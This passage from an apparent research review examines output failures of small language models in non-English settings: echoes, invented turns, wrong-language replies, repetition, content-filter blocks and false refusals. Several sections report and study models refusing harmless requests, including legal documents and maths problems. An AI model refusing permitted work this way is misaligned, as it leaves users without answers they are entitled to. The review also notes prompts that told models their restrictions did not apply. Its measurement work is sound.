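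With Urdu instructions, BLOOMZ-3B gave about 6,800 readable answers, of which roughly 1,950 were correct. That is 28.66% of the readable answers but only 7.40% of all 26,389 questions. Random guessing, which always picks an option, would get 25% on both measures, slightly below the model's first score and far above its second.

The choice can also reverse a comparison between languages. The figures below are percentages, several of them calculated from the published scores and invalid-output rates.

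| Model | Readable answers, English instructions | Readable answers, Urdu instructions | All questions, English instructions | All questions, Urdu instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-1.7B | 30.2 | 30.6 | 29.4 | 23.0 |
| BLOOMZ-3B | 30.7 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 7.4 |
| BLOOMZ-7B | 29.7 | 31.4 | 26.4 | 20.5 |
| Qalb-1.0-8B | 34.8 | 35.6 | 34.8 | 31.5 |
| Alif-1.0-8B | 34.8 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 28.6 |

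BLOOMZ-7B scored about six points lower with Urdu instructions than with English ones when all questions are counted, but it scored higher when only readable answers are counted. Qalb's loss of 3.3 points also disappears when unusable responses are excluded, so it apparently chose answers no less accurately with Urdu instructions. For Alif, unusable responses explain roughly two thirds of the loss. These comparisons are approximate because the questions that a model answered readably may have been easier or harder than the rest.

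Accuracy on readable answers is closer to a measure of the model's knowledge, while accuracy on all questions is closer to what a user would experience, since a user who gets an echo has no answer. Tabassum and colleagues now use accuracy on all questions as their main measure and report the invalid-output rate beside it, so readers can work out accuracy on readable answers.

A score below chance often indicates unusable answers. *INCLUDE* (2024), a set of exam questions in 44 languages, reports that three open-weight models often scored worse than random guessing in languages whose scripts were missing from their known training data. The paper's explanation is that the models probably failed to answer in the right format. But a model can also score below chance with readable answers. On Urdu literature, Qwen3-8B scored 30.8% with English instructions but 17.4% with Urdu ones, which is below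 chance. At most 0.5% of its responses to the whole Urdu test were unusable. The study that reported these scores doesn't explain the below-chance result.

### Why some models failed and others didn't

Current general models gave usable answers more reliably than the rest, which is encouraging for anyone choosing a small model today. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B always gave a readable letter, even though they got more than half the questions wrong. A small model can evidently follow a strict format in Urdu without knowing the subject well.

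Model size doesn't explain the contrast. The smallest of the 30 models, BLOOMZ-1.1B, almost always gave a readable answer, while the larger BLOOMZ models often didn't. But BLOOMZ-1.1B scored about 25% with either set of instructions, so it seems to have produced letters without understanding the questions.

Lack of training in Urdu doesn't explain it either, since Qalb and Alif had extra training in the language and failed mainly when the instructions were in Urdu. Alif and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, but the Instruct model had no unusable responses. The difference must come from the later training or from how well the test prompt matched it. Perhaps Alif's Urdu training consisted largely of free-form requests and replies, so an Urdu instruction led it to respond in that style. Qalb's request for clarification would fit this explanation, but nobody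 has tested it.

The chat template may explain some of BLOOMZ's failures. The researchers ran local models with their own chat templates, but BLOOMZ was trained on individual tasks, not on conversations divided into turns. The unfamiliar format could have caused some failures with both sets of instructions, but it doesn't explain why BLOOMZ-3B's failure rate rose from 6.5% to 74.2% when only the language of the instructions changed. That rise might have happened because most BLOOMZ models were trained on prompts written in English. The 7B version in this test was also trained on machine-translated prompts, and it failed less often than the 3B version in Urdu. But this explanation doesn't fit BLOOMZ-1.1B, which had almost no failures in Urdu.

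The models differ in age, size, pretraining data, fine-tuning and prompt format, so the study can't isolate the cause. Tabassum and colleagues suggest that repetition and blank answers are "consistent with decoding instability" and that echoes show a failure to separate instructions from content. Both suggestions describe the outputs more than they explain them. Finding the cause would require changing one thing at a time, for instance by giving the same model the same Urdu questions in several templates.

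Two other benchmarks suggest that the effect of the instruction language varies by model. In *INCLUDE*, Aya Expanse 8B scored 46.0% with English instructions and 37.2% with instructions in the language of the question, even with five worked examples in the prompt. The instruction language changed how often the Aya Expanse models and some larger ones broke the required format, but seemed to have little effect on their knowledge. *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a benchmark in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English, found that instructions in the Indian languages reduced wrong-language output, especially in smaller models, but lowered performance compared with English instructions.

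In *BHRAM-IL*, accuracy dropped less for models made for Indian languages, such as Krutrim-2, than for other models of similar size. In the Urdu test, the models made for Urdu were affected more than most. Tuning a model for one language therefore doesn't necessarily make it worse at following instructions in that language, but it doesn't guarantee reliable output either.

### Worked examples in the Urdu test

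Tabassum and colleagues also gave four small models one, three or five worked examples. Scores rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, instruction language and number of examples. The table shows the average for the four models.

| Worked examples | English instructions | Urdu instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.32% | 47.33% |
| One | 48.48% | 48.91% |
| Three | 49.53% | 49.77% |
| Five | 49.99% | 49.69% |

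These gains are little evidence about whether examples reduce unusable answers, because the four models tested with them (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) gave almost none to begin with. The largest gain was for Qwen3-8B with Urdu instructions, from 48.73% to 53.56%. That gain of 4.83 points is nearly ten times the model's invalid-output rate, so the examples must have improved the answers themselves. It is still unknown whether examples would have stopped BLOOMZ-3B from returning blanks or Alif from repeating its system prompt, because the researchers didn't run those models with examples.

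### Longer answers about social media posts

Models can fail in more ways when they write out their reasoning. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven open-weight models could judge if a previously fact-checked claim was relevant to a social media post. This task is closer than an exam to answering questions from an article, because the prompt supplies the text to judge, but the final answer is only yes or no.

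The test had 16,000 pairs of posts and claims. In half of them, the post and the claim were in the same language, with 400 pairs for each of 20 languages. The other half combined two languages, such as a Slovak post and an English claim. The researchers tried five ways of prompting:

- a plain request with no examples
- the same with a description of the task
- a description with ten worked examples
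- a request to reason step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting
- a request to translate both texts into English before deciding

They report failed outputs for the last two, which produce longer responses. They also ran the step-by-step prompt on texts that Google's translation service had put into English. Each row in the table covers 16,000 responses.

| Model | Prompt and input | Not in English | Repeated sequences | Refusals |
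|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Step by step, original texts | 4,556 | 215 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Step by step, translated texts | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translate first, original texts | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (larger) | Step by step, original texts | 5,970 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (larger) | Step by step, translated texts | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (larger) | Translate first, original texts | 20 | 33 | 0 |
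| Qwen2.5 7B | Step by step, original texts | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | Step by step, original texts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With step-by-step prompting on the original texts, 28.5% of the 8B model's responses and 37.3% of the 70B model's were in the wrong language. The paper's main text swaps the two percentages, but its detailed counts and appendix support the order here.

"Wrong" here means any language other than English, because the researchers expected English. In the example they print, the 70B model reasoned in French and then gave its verdict in the requested form, "Answer: No". Many users who supply a French text would prefer a French reply, and the verdict is still readable. The 70B model gave more of these responses than the 8B model but judged relevance better.

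The researchers counted a response as wrong-language only if two identification programs both found a language other than English, which should have kept false alarms low. The 8B model failed most often in Polish (568 times), Czech (481) and Dutch (406). Translating the texts into English first reduced its wrong-language responses from 4,556 to zero, which is good evidence that the language of the text influenced the language of the reply. But Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B almost always replied in English to the same untranslated texts, so non-English text doesn't always make a small model switch languages.

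Repetition was much rarer, occurring in 1.3% of the 8B model's step-by-step responses and none of the 70B model's. When asked to translate first, however, the 70B model produced 33 repeating responses and the 8B model none. In one printed example, the even larger Mistral Large repeated "they are like this" again and again while translating a post.

The 8B model refused only five times across the three rows, which is very few given how many posts in the test are about vaccines, war and migration. In the printed example, the post and the claim repeated conspiracy theories about vaccines, and the model replied that it couldn't generate content promoting hate speech. This is a false refusal, because the task was only to judge whether the two texts were related.

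### What the answer format can hide

A program that looks for an answer letter may ignore everything after it. Suppose the question about the road in Bodø had four options and the model correctly answered "B", then wrote a new question about the workers with its own options and answered that with "A". The program would record a correct answer if it takes the first letter and a wrong one if it takes the last, but in either case it would not record that the model invented a turn.

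Both kinds of rule are in use. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), the program removes extra text from multiple-choice answers by keeping only what comes before the line break. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) gives a parsing prompt that asks for only the letter if the response contains one. By contrast, *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) describes a common program for a multilingual mathematics test that finds the last answer label in the response and takes the last number after it. If the model invented and solved a second problem, this program could mark the second answer instead of the first.

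Tabassum and colleagues asked for two lines rather than a single letter, but their program reads the letter from the first line. All five of their examples of unusable responses lack a readable letter, so a valid answer followed by an invented question would probably have counted as valid. The zeros for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B therefore show only that the program always found an answer, and the models may have kept writing after giving it. Llama 2's bar exam responses showed that a model can invent turns even when the questions are multiple-choice.

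An invalid-output rate can also be too high if the program rejects or misreads good answers. Peter and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often wrote its answers with Bengali digits, which the original program misread. Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali, while the smaller 12B version scored 74.0%. After they corrected the program and some faulty questions, the 27B model scored 91.2% and the 12B model 85.6%. Both models are larger than the ones in this report, but a small model that wrote its answers in local digits would have the same problem.

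A short output limit can have a similar effect. *INCLUDE* tested GPT-4o, a larger closed model, with five worked examples and output limits of 50 and 512 tokens. The longer limit raised its score by an average of 3.1 points across 44 languages, but by 17.2 in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian. In the languages with the largest gains, the model often explained the context first, so the shorter limit cut it off before it answered. Readers who saw only the 50-token scores could easily have concluded that the model knew less Uzbek than it did.

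Recording the length of each response would help with both problems. In the Urdu test, an option's letter and text should rarely take more than a few dozen tokens. A readable answer of several hundred tokens would almost certainly contain something extra, and a person could then check whether it was an explanation, repeated text or another question.

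## Refusals, wrong-language replies and off-topic answers

A refusal, a reply in English and an off-topic answer can all be fluent, but a program that searches for an answer letter would reject all three without distinguishing between them. Someone has to read the output to find out why a user got no answer. They also have to check that the output came from the model, because the company hosting the model can block a response too.

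### Why models refuse harmless requests

Developers typically teach a chat model to refuse by training it on harmful requests followed by refusals. These examples don't mark which part of the request is harmful, so the model may learn to refuse based on words that often appear in such requests. In the Bodø article, "sprenge" (to blast) could be one of these words.

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reports that Llama 2 Chat often declined to answer English reasoning tests, including school maths problems, and attributes this to overzealous safety training. The researchers then replaced the system prompt with one telling the model that it was about to be tested, that its answers would cause no harm, and that it should "just answer!" The refusals stopped on every set of questions except CSQA, a test of common sense, where they became less frequent. The paper gives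 no counts. Because only the system prompt had changed, the refusals can't have depended on the questions alone.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested a surface cue in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They gave four small models the same harmless English prompts, on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening claim that the user was a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court. The claim significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and the Swiss model Apertus 8B. Qwen3 8B almost never refused with or without it. In Gemma and Apertus, the claim caused more refusals than a sentence telling the model that its content restrictions didn't apply.

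It is less clear why a user who claims to be a lawyer should get more refusals than an anonymous one. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that these prompts are already close to the boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses, and that the claim pushes them over it. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025), which introduced a test of 8,400 alarming-looking prompts in seven languages, also attributes false refusals to such a boundary. The lawyer experiment fits this explanation but didn't test it.

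Some wording may trigger refusals only in English. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, a large closed model, refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. The researchers attribute this to the model reacting to particular English wording, since developers do most safety training in English. This is plausible, but they couldn't look inside the model to check.

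The length of the text is an unlikely cause of these refusals. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models by asking them to rewrite hateful sentences in several languages without the hate. The sentences they refused to rewrite were about as long as the rest. The paper suggests that slang or idioms may have caused the refusals, but this is a guess.

Models may also refuse because they understand the input poorly. This may explain Llama 2 7B's many refusals in Thai in the cross-lingual retrieval study. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, German or Spanish but 1.50% in Swahili and 2.00% in Zulu. These are only correlations. A proper test would change how well the model understands a request without changing the request, for instance by adding an English translation to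 a Swahili question.

If refusals come from surface cues, a model should refuse less in an unfamiliar language because it doesn't recognise the alarming words, but if they come from poor understanding, it should refuse more. Both explanations could be true of the same model, which may be why measurements in different languages disagree so much.

### Refusals that don't come from the model

A hosting company can run a content filter, separate from the model, that blocks prompts or responses. Users may not be able to tell such a block from a refusal by the model. *HealMed* warns that the differences it reports between models may partly reflect the providers' policies. Running a model on one's own computer avoids these filters, which is why Kucherenko and colleagues ran all four of their models locally.

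The source of a refusal can be hard to find, as a comparison of Norwegian and English shows. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 70 questions about ethics, culture, health and society, without supplying an article. They wrote each prompt in English and Norwegian and requested answers to each version in both languages. Of the 1,400 intended responses, 26 were missing, all after Norwegian prompts. The researchers attribute the missing responses to content filters.

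Six of the 26 responded to a question about whether it is ethical to genetically modify humans. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Phi-4-multimodal each failed to answer it twice, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered. Only the three models that failed ran on Microsoft's Azure service, so an Azure filter is a more likely cause than all three models being sensitive to the same topic. Phi-4-multimodal is a small open-weight model, so a user running it on their own computer might have got an answer.

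The other 20 responses, which are harder to explain, came from two requests to translate a harmless text about a heart examination into Norwegian. All five models failed on both requests whenever the prompt was in Norwegian. Filters on separate services would be unlikely to all block such a text. Perhaps the researchers translated the medical text along with the rest of the prompt, which would have left nothing to translate. Their scripts didn't record why each response ended, so this is a guess. At most, only the six responses about genetic modification are evidence that Norwegian wording triggers a block.

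The same study also shows a drawback of splitting Norwegian words into more tokens. Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts had 20% fewer words than English answers to English prompts, but 31% more tokens. Most models had a 1,000-token limit. Of the 110 responses that seemed to break off mid-sentence, 58 were Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts. Phi-4-multimodal produced 21 of those, compared with 2 when both the prompt and the answer were in English.

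A third kind of "refusal" is a correct answer. If someone asks how many workers are repairing the road in Bodø and the article doesn't give the number, a good model should say so. Researchers can distinguish this from a false refusal only by checking the article.

### How often small models refuse

The most relevant figures come from a second test by Kucherenko and colleagues, which used real documents. They took 1,652 paragraphs from the facts sections of 200 criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and asked the four small chat models to extract the key information in English, French and German. The French and German tests fit the subject of this report, except that the models had to extract information instead of answering a specific question. The table shows the percentage of paragraphs for which each model refused, with and without the claim to work for a supreme court.

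| Model | English | French | German | English, with claim | French, with claim | German, with claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 69.0 | 23.4 | 28.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 19.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Refusals depended far more on the model than on the language. Llama 3.1 refused a quarter of the German paragraphs even when the user claimed no role, while Gemma and Qwen refused almost none. Descriptions of crimes are more likely to cause refusals than an article about a closed road, but newspapers print many crime reports, and Llama could well refuse some of those too.

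The claim had its largest effect on Llama in English and on Apertus in French. It barely affected Llama's refusals of German judgments, but roughly tripled Llama's refusals of the German versions of the prompts about violence and crime. The effect of a language therefore varies with the prompts, even within one model. The researchers read German responses from Apertus that their detector had counted as answers to those prompts, and found no missed refusals.

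Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested many more languages and did not supply texts. They took harmful English prompts, removed the harmful words, translated the rest and filled the gaps with harmless words. In an invented example, "How do I build a bomb at home?" might become "How do I build a bookcase at home?" The table shows the percentage of these harmless prompts that three small models refused on safety grounds. It includes the average for the other languages and results for six of them.

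| Language | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.8 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| Average of other languages | 10.3 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| French | 24.0 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Danish | 16.0 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| German | 13.8 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Hindi | 17.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Greek | 10.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Amharic | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

All three models refused less often on average outside English, as one would expect if refusals depend on recognising alarming words. A low refusal rate doesn't mean the answers were useful. In Amharic, the models may have understood too little of the prompt to recognise anything dangerous in it. The rates may also be too high in general, because human reviewers agreed that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.

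Apertus refused more often than Llama on average here, but Llama refused far more often when the models were given court judgments. A model's refusal rate on one set of prompts would therefore be a poor guide to how it handles a user's documents.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts written to look unsafe, into 11 languages. Qwen2.5 7B refused harmless prompts too often in all 11. Translation may have contributed. An English speaker can "kill" a computer program, but a literal translation would sound more violent in a language that doesn't use the verb this way. A model judge rated nearly all the translations faithful, though it could easily have missed such shifts.

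*TukaBench* (2026) found a third pattern when it tested models on harmless prompts in English and six African languages. The models often refused about half of the prompts, with no clear difference between English and the African languages. So we can't say in general whether a model will refuse more or less when the user switches from English to another language.

### Chat-model habits in 31 languages

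*MultiLoKo* describes several behaviors of chat models, including refusals. Native speakers of each of 31 languages wrote its questions on local topics, using Wikipedia articles that the models didn't see. The prompts asked for only a short answer, such as a name or number. Every model of known size had at least 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to small models.

Some chat models refused questions that they wrongly treated as inappropriate, for example because the person asked about was under 18. Others answered in a full sentence when asked for only a year. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash put "answer is" before most of their English answers, a mild form of echo, since the prompt ends with those words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long explanations in English from which the researchers couldn't reliably extract an answer, but it didn't do so in other languages. These problems were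 often worse in English, so a model that follows a format badly in English won't necessarily do worse in Norwegian. The paper doesn't count how often each problem occurred.

Base models given five examples kept to the requested format much better. The table compares the base and chat versions of four models by the average percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

| Model | Base, five examples | Chat, no examples |
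|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9 | 21.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7 | 2.5 |

Because the prompts differed, the gap doesn't show that chat training harmed the models. The scoring program also deleted everything after the first line break in base models' replies, including any invented question, which helped hide a likely failure. The finding that base models followed the format is therefore safest to apply only to the first line.

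### Recognising the language but replying in English

Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (*CaLMQA*, 2024) asked models questions in 23 languages that call for answers of a paragraph or more, such as questions about local customs. Each prompt contained only the question, with no article, examples or instruction about which language to answer in. They used software to identify the language of each answer, excluding four languages that it couldn't recognise reliably. They counted an answer as repetitive if a sequence of at least 20 tokens occurred at least four times.

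| Model | Repetitive | Wrong language | Neither problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60% | 78.61% | 20.83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 12.74% | 32.62% | 57.83% |
| Aya 13B | 52.34% | 21.61% | 37.76% |

All three open-weight models are larger than those in this report, although Aya 13B is close in size. The percentages are averages across 19 languages, including English and Spanish, and Llama 3 rarely wrote in any language but those two. If it always answered English and Spanish questions in the right language, it did so for only about 12% of questions in the other 17.

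Llama 3's low repetition rate mostly reflects how well it writes English, because most of its answers were in English when they should have been in another language. Arora and colleagues think it likely that Llama 3 had less tendency to fall into a loop in English because it had far more training in English than in a language like Tswana. They could have tested this by making Llama 3 answer in each language and measuring repetition again. Aya 13B tried to answer in the right language much more often, but it repeated itself in more than half of its answers. A study that measured only repetition would therefore have ranked Llama 3 well ahead of Aya.

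The model often seemed to identify the prompt's language. In 37.87% of its responses, it gave the language's English name, as in "I see you're speaking in Balochi!" Some replies in English may therefore have been a default rather than a failure to identify the language, particularly as the prompts didn't ask for a reply in another language. Datta and colleagues had the same problem with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, so they wrote instructions in each language telling the model to use only that language. In the fact-checking study, Llama 3.1 did the opposite, often reasoning in another language when the researchers wanted English.

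About 20% of Llama 3's responses contained a word such as "translate" or "translation". Some of these contained an apology for not understanding and a request to rephrase the question in English. Others gave a translation of the question instead of an answer. These translations are close to prompt echoes, since the user gets the question back in another language, but a simple search for copied words would miss them.

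Apologies are also the best evidence that poor understanding can lead a model to decline. Words such as "sorry", "apologize" or "understand" appeared in 31.47% of Mixtral's responses in low-resource languages and in none of its responses in high-resource ones. A good answer may also contain the word "understand", but that can't explain so large a difference. These replies raised no safety concern, so they aren't false refusals. The difference was much smaller for Llama 3, at 14.74% against 10.48%, so that model must often have apologised for other reasons.

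### Whether drift is a separate failure

Suppose the model answers the question about the road in Bodø with the sentence about Norwegian salmon. It may have misinterpreted the Norwegian question and answered the misinterpreted version, or it may have interpreted the question correctly and then produced unrelated text. The output is the same in both cases, but drift would be a separate failure with its own cause only in the second.

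There is reasonable evidence that off-topic answers are more common in some languages than in English. In *TukaBench*, harmless prompts in African languages led to more "deflection", a category that combines off-target and incoherent output. Refusals did not show this difference, so it is useful to count them separately from deflections. But the paper treats deflection as a sign that the model failed to understand the prompt, and the combined category makes it impossible to tell how many of the answers were fluent but off-topic.

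Other evidence also suggests that most off-topic answers begin with a misunderstood question. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters could state the purpose of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Failed output was also more common in those languages. In the cross-lingual retrieval study, gibberish was most frequent in languages that rarely appeared in Llama 2's training data.

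Some off-topic answers may instead be disguised refusals. Kucherenko and colleagues warn that a model may respond with completely irrelevant information rather than openly decline. A program that searches for refusal phrases would count such a response as an answer, and a person might reasonably call it drift.

Some small models without instruction tuning replied to English requests with unrelated computer code, as described in the first section. This is the best sign that drift can occur without a language problem. Chat models did this less often. In the Norwegian and English comparison, answers to the same question were similar in meaning across all four combinations of languages, averaging about 0.83 on a scale where 1 means identical. An average that high makes frequent drift unlikely, but it could hide a few cases, and most of the models were large.

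The evidence therefore supports counting drift as a separate type of output when small chat models answer from a non-English article, but it is too weak to treat drift as a separate cause. Researchers could investigate the cause by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, to explain each question that led to an off-topic answer. If the model explained "Når åpner veien igjen?" correctly but had answered it with the sentence about salmon, misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation.

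## Experiments that change the prompt or the training

Most of the studies so far compared finished models on a fixed prompt. Repeating a test after changing one thing, such as the examples in the prompt or the fine-tuning data, can reveal more about why a model fails. Several experiments do this, though many are in English and few give the model an article.

### Making the model write the user's next message

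*Beyond the Assistant Turn* tested 11 open-weight models on 2,806 English prompts, which included school maths problems, science questions and tests of following instructions. After a model finished its answer, the researchers added the marker that opens a user's turn and had the model continue from there. A judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave each message the models wrote this way one of eight labels. The table shows the results with greedy decoding for three model families and omits the label "other", which was hardly ever used.

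| What the model wrote as the user | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier prompt again | 78.5% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Its own answer again | 0.0% | 70.2% | 23.0% |
| Planning, as if still answering | 0.4% | 6.8% | 43.0% |
| A very short or empty message | 16.6% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Malformed text | 0.8% | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| A new task | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| A plausible reply to the answer | 2.1% | 4.2% | 1.9% |

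The 78.5% is the pooled rate for the Qwen3.5 family; the first section wrongly gave it as the rate for the 27-billion-parameter model alone. That model restated the prompt every time on the maths problems. People who checked a sample of messages agreed with the judge 90.5% of the time on whether a message was a genuine reply, but only 58.5% on the exact label, so small differences between the rows mean little.

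Here the software ended the answer and forced the model to write the user's turn, so the results give no estimate of *p*, the chance that a model stops on its own after an answer. They show only what a model tends to write once a user's turn has begun.

Qwen3.5 mostly copies, and new tasks, the label closest to an invented question, made up at most 1.4% of the messages in any family. If the same habits apply when a model runs past its answer, Qwen3.5 would be more likely to repeat "Når åpner veien igjen?" ("When does the road reopen?") than to invent a question about how many workers there are. It might also print the whole article again, since the article is part of the prompt. A detector that compares only the start of the output with the prompt would miss an echo that comes after the answer.

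The answer seemed to have little influence on what Qwen3.5 wrote next. When the researchers cut off the end of each answer to a maths problem, the share of GLM-4.7's replies that were genuine rose from 1% to 55%, often because there was now a flaw to point out, while Qwen3.5-27B's share stayed at zero. Adding a question such as "What do you think?" to the answer changed 99% of GLM-4.7's messages on one test but only 6.3% of Qwen3.5-27B's.

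With sampling at the highest level of randomness tested, however, Qwen3.5-27B wrote genuine replies to 22% of its maths answers, and the four Qwen3.5 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for 4.7% to 13.7%. Copying the prompt was therefore the most probable continuation, but the models could also produce others.

One possible reason for the copying is that chat training consisted largely of single questions with single answers, so a user marker usually came before a new request. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples of longer conversations. Genuine replies rose from 1% to 48% on one test, but accuracy on the maths problems fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its output, raised genuine replies only to 10% but didn't reduce maths accuracy.

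The fine-tuning computed the loss only on the assistant's turns, yet it greatly changed what the model wrote as a user. This complicates the dispute over training on prompts, because the way a model writes users' messages can evidently change even when those messages are left out of the loss.

### Adding worked examples

Adding worked examples to the prompt requires no training, and it eliminated off-prompt outputs in *A Comparative Analysis of Conversational Large Language Models in Knowledge-Based Text Generation*, the English study of structured facts mentioned in the first section. The study compared prompts that contained only an instruction with prompts that also included three examples, written as earlier turns of the conversation.

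Two researchers examined 75 low-scoring outputs for each kind of prompt. When the prompt included no examples, the base model LLaMA 7B failed to produce the requested output in 65% of these cases, compared with 27% for Vicuna 7B, a chat model made from LLaMA. The published inaccuracy rates cover only outputs that attempted the task, so the table below converts them to shares of all outputs examined.

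| Output | LLaMA, no examples | LLaMA, three examples | Vicuna, no examples | Vicuna, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the request | 65% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Attempted it, with inaccurate content | 21% | 61% | 30% | 48% |
| Attempted it, with no inaccuracy found | 14% | 39% | 43% | 52% |

LLaMA's figures support the earlier explanation that more attempts meant more chances to be wrong. Its inaccurate outputs nearly tripled as a share of all outputs, but the share of its attempts that were inaccurate hardly changed, from 60% to 61%. Vicuna's rate rose from 41% to 48%, which could be due to chance in samples this small. The sample consisted of the worst outputs, so a typical user would see fewer problems of either kind.

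Examples gave the models more text to copy. Each example began its answer with "Output text:", and the models often repeated this label or parts of the prompt. The researchers also cleaned the outputs by removing this copied text and scored them again. They used BLEU, which measures the word sequences an output shares with a reference text, here on a scale from 0 to 1. LLaMA scored 0.06 without examples or cleaning, 0.11 with examples alone, 0.15 with cleaning alone, and 0.38 with both. Apparently, the examples made LLaMA's own text much better, but copied material kept the uncleaned score low.

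Including examples in the prompt may not stop a model from inventing turns. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* prints a bar exam question that a model invented after a prompt containing a worked example. Presenting examples as earlier turns, each with its own end-of-turn token, should reduce this risk. In *M2QA*, Llama 2 scored far better with that layout than with all the examples in one message. The few-shot gains in the Urdu test can't show whether examples prevent invented turns, because those models already gave readable answers.

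When questions are about articles, each example in the prompt needs its own article, so three examples would make the prompt about four times as long. That could be a serious problem for a small model running on a home computer, especially in a language that takes more tokens than English.

### What a little fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can quickly teach a model to finish its answers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on past exam questions from seven areas of law. It repeated the training with different numbers of questions, up to 225 per area or as many as were available. The table shows the average share of responses in which the paper's script couldn't find the letter of the chosen option.

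| Training questions per area | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 30.5% |
| 1 | 31.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 75 | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 225 | 5.0% | 0.7% |

Training on ten questions per area took about 40 minutes on a single graphics processor. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 18.5% to 31.7%, but these figures count unreadable responses as wrong. Among readable responses, its accuracy was about 32% before training and 33% afterwards. Llama 3's accuracy on readable responses rose from about 51% to 53% with 20 questions per area. This small amount of training therefore taught the models how to present an answer but taught them very little law.

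The untrained models' results depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 3's average of 30.5% came from many combinations of settings, including three answer layouts. The median was only 6%, but with the worst combination every response was unreadable. Someone who tried only one combination could have concluded either that the model needed no training or that it was useless without it.

These figures exclude Llama 2's invented questions, which the script usually removed before looking for the letter. The researchers say that fine-tuning reduced the problem but don't give a rate. They also report that one training question per area was enough to stop both models from repeating sentences until they reached the token limit. Both improvements make sense if the models had learned when to produce their end-of-turn tokens. The test was in English and supplied no article, but learning where to end an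 answer may well transfer to other tasks.

### Training in Turkish, Bangla and Nepali

A Turkish experiment is closer to the conditions of the road example. In *Automating Turkish Educational Quiz Generation Using Large Language Models*, Zeinalipour, Keptiğ and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B school texts in Turkish and had them write quiz questions with answers about each text, rather than answer a question. Human reviewers put every output that the two models produced before training in the lowest of five categories, which was for questions that were wrong, misleading or unrelated to the text.

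After the researchers trained the models on 8,000 texts with quizzes written by GPT-4 Turbo, many of the questions they generated earned the top rating. The 7B model's ROUGE-L overlap with the reference quizzes (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 2.86 to 49.01 for short-answer questions and from 3.88 to 12.11 for multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the reference quizzes, so part of the increase may come from imitating its style.

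Zeinalipour and colleagues say that the untrained models couldn't generate questions in Turkish, but it is hard to tell what went wrong, because the lowest category could include English questions, copied instructions or nonsense. The long English instructions for multiple-choice questions, which required output in a strict data format, may have been as much of an obstacle as the Turkish text. Training on thousands of articles followed by questions and answers could also make a model more likely to add a quiz when the user wants only one answer. The researchers had no reason to test this, but it would be worth testing before reusing such a dataset for question answering.

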